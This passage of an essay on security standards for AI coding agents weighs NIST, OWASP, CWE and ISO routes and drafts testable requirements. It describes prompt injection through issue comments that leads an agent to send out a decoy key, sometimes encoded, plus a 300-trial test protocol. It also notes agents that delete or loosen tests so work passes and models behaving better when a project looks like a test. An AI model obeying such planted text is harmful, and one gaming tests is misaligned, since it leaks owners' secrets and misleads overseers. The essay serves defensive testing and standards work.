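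AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. This is a reasonable answer, and most auditors have no such stake. But Mindgard points out that AIUC's stake is its commission, while the partner insurer pays the claims. The incentive also extends only to losses the policy covers. If an attacker used a hijacked agent to publish malicious code, the people who installed it might have no claim under the vendor's policy.

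AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few certifiers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". In Plugin4Shell, for example, four coding agents shared the same flaw. If AIUC's scenarios omitted such a flaw, every affected product could pass.

Vendors could address some of these doubts by publishing more results, without exposing details useful to attackers. For each type of risk, they could state the number of attempts and failures, the pass mark, the model version and whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product. Buyers can already ask for this information, along with Zeltser's list of the exact agent, tools and data flows the audit covered.

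## How standards bodies could add the missing vulnerabilities

A buyer can question each vendor about its coding agent, but auditors will apply the same test to every agent only if a standards body publishes one. That body could amend a general standard such as the SSDF, write a separate standard for AI, adapt existing controls through an overlay, start by adding the weaknesses to the CWE catalogue, or leave the work to certification companies. Each option has advocates, some of whom would profit from it.

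### The routes and their advocates

Amending a general standard has the widest reach, because companies already follow these documents and contracts cite them. Sonar has published a detailed proposal for the SSDF. Under secure coding (PW.5), it wants NIST to recognise that teams give an agent their rules in its prompt instead of training it. It also wants NIST to make code review (PW.7) and testing (PW.8) mandatory when an AI writes the code, and to state that an AI reviewer cannot replace tools that give the same result every time.

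The proposal closely matches the products Sonar sells. It warns about prompt injection, but its specific changes all concern the code, and none limits what an agent can access. "Mandatory" also fits poorly in a voluntary framework, although NIST could get much of the benefit by removing the choice between human review and automated analysis in PW.7. Sonar's best idea is to require proof that code met a defined standard before release, whoever wrote it. An auditor could apply that rule without knowing which lines came from an LLM.

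The proposal cites a document from May 2026, so it came too late for the draft of NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), whose comment period had closed on 30 January. Shostack + Friends' *NIST 800-218 revision*, a short public reaction to the draft, does not mention AI, but its suggestion that NIST write about software security issues instead of software vulnerabilities would help here. The broader term would cover a stolen publishing key even if the released software has no vulnerability.

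A much smaller amendment would also help. NIST asked reviewers for more examples, and one under the task on hardening developers' machines (PO.5.2) could read, "Keep publishing keys out of any environment where an agent reads text from outsiders." The example would not be binding, but auditors could cite it, and two auditors would be less likely to reach opposite conclusions about the same review bot.

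Supporters of new AI standards think the existing ones leave out too much. FDD (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, argued in a public comment that existing frameworks "do not fully address" the vulnerabilities that AI agents introduce. It pointed out that an attack on an agent can manipulate its actions, not just its output. This argument supports new requirements, but they could in principle be added to an existing standard.

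The ASVS is the wrong place for most of the missing vulnerabilities. According to Yardeni, the working group tests a requirement by asking whether an application is specifically less secure without it. Even a sensible rule about the keys on a developer's laptop fails that test. OWASP can put the rule into the AISVS without reopening the decision about the ASVS.

The drawback is that a team with a coding agent must then work with the ASVS, the AISVS and the SSDF at once. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) reports that seven organisations, including OWASP and NIST, formed a group in April to coordinate their guidance. Rob T. Lee of SANS, which trains security staff, says students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. The members plan to share their roadmaps and agree on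 definitions of basic terms such as "risk".

One part of OWASP has already contributed a taxonomy that uses the open platform OpenCRE to link related controls in different standards. The ASVS working group also chose OpenCRE when it dropped its own mappings to CWE and NIST documents. If the links work well, OWASP could write a requirement about coding agents once, and NIST could refer to it.

NIST is the main advocate of overlays. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that NIST chose to build on existing resources after hearing from workshop participants. Digital Health Insights lists coding assistants among the systems that the planned overlay for single agents should cover. Overlays offer little to a volunteer project, which has no catalogue of enterprise controls to adapt.

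Extending the weakness catalogue first would give testers, scanners and incident reports a shared label before anyone agrees on a requirement. Cisco argues that engineers who understand a weakness can fix it before deployment and save money, though Cisco sells AI security products and owns a company that helps lead the CWE working group on AI. There is some evidence that people use new labels quickly. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a flaw in the code-hosting product GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The flaw's record dates from February 2025, less than three months after MITRE released the entry on prompt injection.

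Some of the catalogue's general entries apply to AI products. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 weaknesses, 13 of them general, such as missing authorisation and path traversal. A tester could already file a finding about a review bot with deployment keys under CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, for which MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name. None of the 17 covers invented packages or weakened tests.

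MITRE notes in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* that it is still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. When an LLM invents a package name, the attack is to register that name, and the weakness is that the agent installs a package nobody has checked. Only the weakness belongs in CWE. A CWE entry alone doesn't oblige anyone to fix the weakness, so a requirement to fix it has to come from elsewhere.

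Certification companies can act soonest, and they can refuse a certificate to a vendor that fails. Beard, whose employer sells testing, makes a fair argument for it: governance documents alone do not prove that controls work. The certifier still needs a good list of requirements. For web applications, OWASP writes the ASVS and CREST accredits the firms that test against it, so OWASP does not sell assessments against its own standard. A similar scheme for the AISVS would avoid much of the conflict of interest that critics see in AIUC-1.

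### How a change gets adopted

Anyone can suggest a change to the AISVS by opening an issue on GitHub, and the maintainers may then ask for a pull request. According to OWASP, a minor version can add, remove or edit requirements within the existing structure, while changes to chapters and sections need a major version. A new requirement on agents' permissions could therefore go into version 1.01, which is in progress, but a chapter on coding tools would have to wait for version 2.0. OWASP locks each released version, so later changes don't affect contracts that cite version 1.0.

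NIST publishes a draft, takes comments for several weeks and then issues a final text without a ballot. The AI profile of the SSDF, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), came out as a draft on 29 April and was open for comments until 2 June. NIST lists the final version under 26 July. For the overlays, NIST (2025) also opened a Slack channel where anyone interested can contribute during drafting.

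The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) needs the agreement of national standards bodies to approve a standard. According to ISO, a proposal first goes to a three-month vote, in which a simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve it and at least five must nominate experts. A working group writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until its members reach consensus. All national members then have three months to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A final two-month yes-or-no vote has the same thresholds.

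The three ballots take eight months in total, so most of the time goes on drafting and reaching consensus. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Norwegian training course on standards work, gives nine months for the shortest path and up to 36 for the default one. ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on threats to AI systems, took longer than either. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* dates the start of the project to 2022, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the standard on 14 October. The last stage alone, from the public draft in BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity* (2025) to publication, took 18 months.

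MITRE takes public submissions for CWE and refines them in working groups. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) thanks 26 people from chip makers, universities and government for one new hardware entry, which they drafted partly with AI. The prompt injection entry, CWE-1427, also had several contributors. MITRE built it from submissions made in March 2023, August 2023 and June 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*.

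| Change | Starting point | Publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI profile of the SSDF | Draft, 29 April 2024 | 26 July 2024 | 3 months |
| SSDF 1.2 | Draft, 17 December 2025 | Not final in May 2026 | More than 4 months |
| NIST's overlay for single agents | Concept paper, 14 August 2025 | No draft by early December 2026 | More than 15 months |
| CWE-1427, prompt injection | First submission, 27 March 2023 | 19 November 2024 | 20 months |
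| ASVS 5.0 | Plan, 15 May 2022 | 30 May 2025 | 3 years |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | 2022 | 14 October 2026 | About 4 years |

These timelines have different starting points, which makes NIST look faster than it is. The AI profile took nine months from the presidential order of October 2023, but it had a political deadline. NIST has moved slowly on the overlays, which apparently have no such deadline. A minor version of the AISVS or an added example in the SSDF looks like the fastest way to get wording into a public standard. ISO is a better place for requirements that have already worked elsewhere.

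### A behavioural requirement worked through

This example requirement does not come from any published standard: "Verify that repository content from outsiders cannot make the coding agent run a command or send data out without approval."

It sounds clear, but two auditors could test it in completely different ways. A coding agent runs commands all day, so the auditor has to distinguish a planted command from one the task needs. The word "cannot" is also too strong for any test of a model, because a test can only show that an attack did not work. The requirement would need a test procedure with definitions such as these:

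| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| System | The product, model version, rules file, MCP servers, permissions and approval settings that the team really uses |
| Outsider | Anyone who cannot merge code into the project |
| Content | Issue titles, comments, pull requests, package documentation, test files and error logs |
| Successful attack | The agent runs a planted command, or a decoy key leaves the environment, and no person has approved that exact action |
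| Attack set | 300 different texts, 50 for each kind of content, drawn at random from a larger pool that the vendor has not seen |
| Trials | One per text, each in a fresh session |
| Pass mark | No successful attacks, and at least 90% of the ordinary tasks completed |
| Retest | After any change to the system, after the publication of a relevant new attack, and at least every three months |

In one trial, the tester copies the news site's project, puts a decoy key where the real one would be and asks the agent to fix the order of the articles. A comment on the issue contains an instruction for agents to send the key to a server the tester controls. Afterwards, the tester checks the command log, the network traffic, and all of the agent's comments and commits. An agent can disguise a key by encoding it, so any connection the task did not need also counts as a failure until someone explains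 it.

The pass mark includes ordinary tasks because an agent that refuses every task would otherwise get a perfect score. The test project should also resemble a real one, since a model may behave more carefully if the project looks like a test.

Three hundred trials without a success do not prove that the success rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time:

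(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 trials produces a successful attack, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is about 3/300, or 1% (the exact value is 0.99%). If the true rate were 1% or more, a test of 300 trials would produce at least one successful attack at least 95% of the time.

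A limit of 1% may be too high for a bot that outsiders can approach as often as they like. To show a rate below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 clean trials. A single success in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need roughly 475 trials in all, with no further success, to bring the bound back to 1%.

The standard would also have to stop a vendor from repeating the test until it passes. An agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean round. If the vendor can run ten rounds and show only the best one, the chance of getting at least one clean round rises to about 40%. The report should include every round and what the vendor changed between them.

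Independence matters as much as the number of trials. If the tester tried only ten texts 30 times each, there would still be 300 trials, but the repetitions would add almost no information if each text either always works on this agent or never does. Even if all ten texts failed, about a quarter of the texts in the pool they came from could still succeed.

The bound also applies only to the average over the whole pool. Each kind of content gets just 50 trials, so passing all of them bounds the failure rate for that kind at about 6%. An agent that obeys 5% of the attacks in error logs would pass all 50 of its error-log trials about 8% of the time.

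Above all, the calculation holds only for attacks like the ones in the pool. A real attacker keeps looking for a text that works rather than picking one at random, and Claude Opus 5 went from one of the better results to the worst when the testers' attacker improved. Testers should add a separate round of attacks adapted to the agent. They cannot apply the 3/n rule to that round, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. They can instead report how much effort they spent and whether they succeeded, which is less tidy but closer to what a buyer needs to know.

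### Requirements on what an agent can reach

A requirement on architecture avoids most of these difficulties. One could read, "Verify that an agent that reads text from outsiders has no secrets within reach." An auditor can check this by inspection. For the news site's review bot, the auditor would list the environment variables, the folders it can open, the permissions of its access token and the addresses it can contact. If the deployment key is on the list, the bot fails. The auditor doesn't need a set of attacks, and a cleverer comment from a stranger does not change the result.

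The difficult part is deciding what counts as "within reach", because it has to include indirect routes, such as the shared cache at Cline and the parent process in Gemini CLI, and auditors will sometimes miss one.

A tester can look for such mistakes without fooling the model. The tester takes the model's place, runs commands with exactly the agent's permissions and tries to get a decoy key. This simulates an agent under an attacker's complete control, so the result doesn't depend on how well the current model resists injection. It does depend on the tester's skill, and a few hours of failed attempts are weaker evidence of security than knowing that the agent's environment contains no key.

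Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, takes the same approach in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list. He recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. David C of the NCSC reached a similar conclusion by considering how LLMs process text. On this view, a standard should treat a model's resistance to injection only as an additional protection.

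The objection to these limits is that they make agents less useful, especially when a task needs private data, as in customer support. FDD also stresses the operational benefits of agents and sees the question for government as how to deploy them, not whether to. Teams may ignore a standard that forbids too much.

For many coding tasks, a team can keep most of the benefit of using an agent by splitting the work. An agent working in an environment without keys reads the issue from a stranger and proposes a change. After a person approves the change, an ordinary program that reads no instructions from the issue publishes it. The team loses some speed but can still use the agent for the part it does best. Cline would have lost little this way, because its agent only had to sort issues.

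Some tasks require an agent to handle outsiders' text and private data together. The behavioural test is most valuable for these tasks, because the architecture leaves a risk that testers have to measure. For all other agents, the rule on secrets should come first, because it takes less work to check and a pass remains valid until the configuration changes.

### Shorter drafts for the other gaps

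A draft requirement for invented packages could read: "Verify that a check outside the model blocks any new package younger than the team's minimum age before its installation scripts run." To test this, the auditor publishes a harmless package on a private registry and asks the agent to use it the same day. The package's installation script creates a file, and the team fails if that file appears.

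The team could choose a limit between Janca's seven days and the 30 days in OWASP's cheat sheet, with an exception for urgent security fixes to packages it already uses. At a higher level, the standard could require a list of approved packages to stop attackers who register a name and wait out the limit. The wording would fit in the AISVS chapter on agents, and NIST could add it to the SSDF as an example under PW.4.1.

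For missing authorisation checks, the ASVS lacks a rule about evidence, which could read: "Verify that a test with at least two accounts supports every authorisation requirement marked as passed; a scanner report alone is not sufficient." By Yardeni's criterion, this rule concerns the assessment more than the application, so OWASP might prefer to put it in the ASVS's guidance for assessors or in the WSTG.

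OWASP's *Introducing the 5.0 release of the ASVS* (2025) says that the standard now requires documented security decisions, to allow for differences between organisations. On the news site, a written rule that only the author may open a draft would give the tester something to check. The team could also show the rule to the coding agent before it writes the page.

A useful draft requirement for tests that an agent edits would be: "Verify that the build server runs the previous version of the tests on every change by an agent, and that a person approves each failure." If the agent deletes the test for the order of articles, or loosens it so that any list passes, the old test still runs and fails if the order is wrong. Legitimate changes in behaviour will also fail the old tests, so a person has to decide whether to approve each failure. The agent must not have permission to edit the build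 script that enforces the rule.

An auditor can check this requirement by submitting a change that introduces a bug and deletes the test that would catch it. The requirement doesn't address misleading mocks in new tests, and it would probably annoy developers during a large rewrite, when hundreds of old tests may fail for good reasons. It would still be considerably better than no rule. NIST could address the same problem by adding an example under PW.8.2.

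### Objections

Many people doubt that standards can keep up with AI. ISO27001security complains that risks and controls change daily while an ISO standard takes three years or more. It also finds ISO/IEC 27090 too narrow, because the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and barely covers design flaws, bugs and insiders. An agent that loosens a test without an attacker's involvement would fall outside that focus. But ISO27001security adds that ISO keeps improving its standards, so later editions could fix a weak first one.

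Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security* quotes NIST representative Pillitteri as saying that the agency can now "rapidly issue updates" to its control catalogue. The long wait for the agent overlay suggests that publishing is not the slow part. Standards bodies would do better to keep the parts that age quickly out of the standard. The requirement and the pass mark can stay the same for years, while a separate attack set, labelled with its date, changes every quarter. For example, the rule about secrets within reach would need little revision even if every current model were replaced.

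Checklists can also encourage people to pass a check without fixing the underlying problem. Yardeni's demonstration of two ASVS requirements shows how easily this happens and how a precise requirement can prevent it. A program was supposed to allow five attempts at a login code but allowed 47 out of 50. A first repair made the shared data safe to use, as requirement 15.4.1 demands, and the tool that looks for such errors reported no more of them. A developer who only wanted a clean tool report would have stopped there, but the program still checked the number of attempts and updated it in two separate steps, which violates 15.4.2.

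Requirements that a company can meet with a document are the most vulnerable to box-ticking. "The company has a policy on coding agents" is easy to satisfy, but satisfying it is almost no evidence of security. Each of the drafts above describes a test that an auditor can run and that visibly fails if the protection is missing. A company can still prepare one compliant project for the audit and work differently everywhere else, so auditors should choose the projects themselves.

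The objection that the evidence is thin is stronger for some requirements than for others. Infosecurity Magazine notes that prompt injection tops OWASP's list despite few recorded incidents. Sonar reports roughly 1,200 security issues per million lines of unchecked generated code but gives no comparable figure for code that people wrote, so its figure would be a poor basis for stricter rules on generated code alone.

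A standards body doesn't need to know how common an attack is before it adopts an easy precaution. The theft at Cline and the demonstrations at Black Hat prove that the mechanism works, and removing an unnecessary key from a bot takes little work. Running three hundred trials every quarter takes much more, and nobody has shown that agents that pass such a test suffer fewer attacks. Standards bodies could reasonably make that test optional at first and collect results. Better labels in CWE would also help, because incident reports could then be counted by cause.

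Small projects are the hardest case. A volunteer maintainer cannot run hundreds of attacks whenever a vendor changes its model. OWASP's three levels offer a partial solution, and most of the work could move to companies that serve many projects at once:

| Draft requirement | Suggested level | Who could do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| No secrets within reach of an agent that reads outsiders' text | 1 | The code-hosting platform, through safe default settings |
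| Age check before a new package is installed | 1 | The package manager or the agent's vendor |
| Old tests run on every change by an agent | 2 | The code-hosting platform, as a ready-made build step |
| Authorisation tests with two accounts | 2 | The project, since only its members know the rules |
| 300 trials with injected instructions | 3 | The agent's vendor, for its default configuration |

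A maintainer who keeps the vendor's defaults could rely on the vendor's published test, but connecting another MCP server or giving the agent a new key would create a system the vendor hadn't tested. The maintainer would then have to run the trials again or, with much less work, keep the agent away from issues filed by outsiders.
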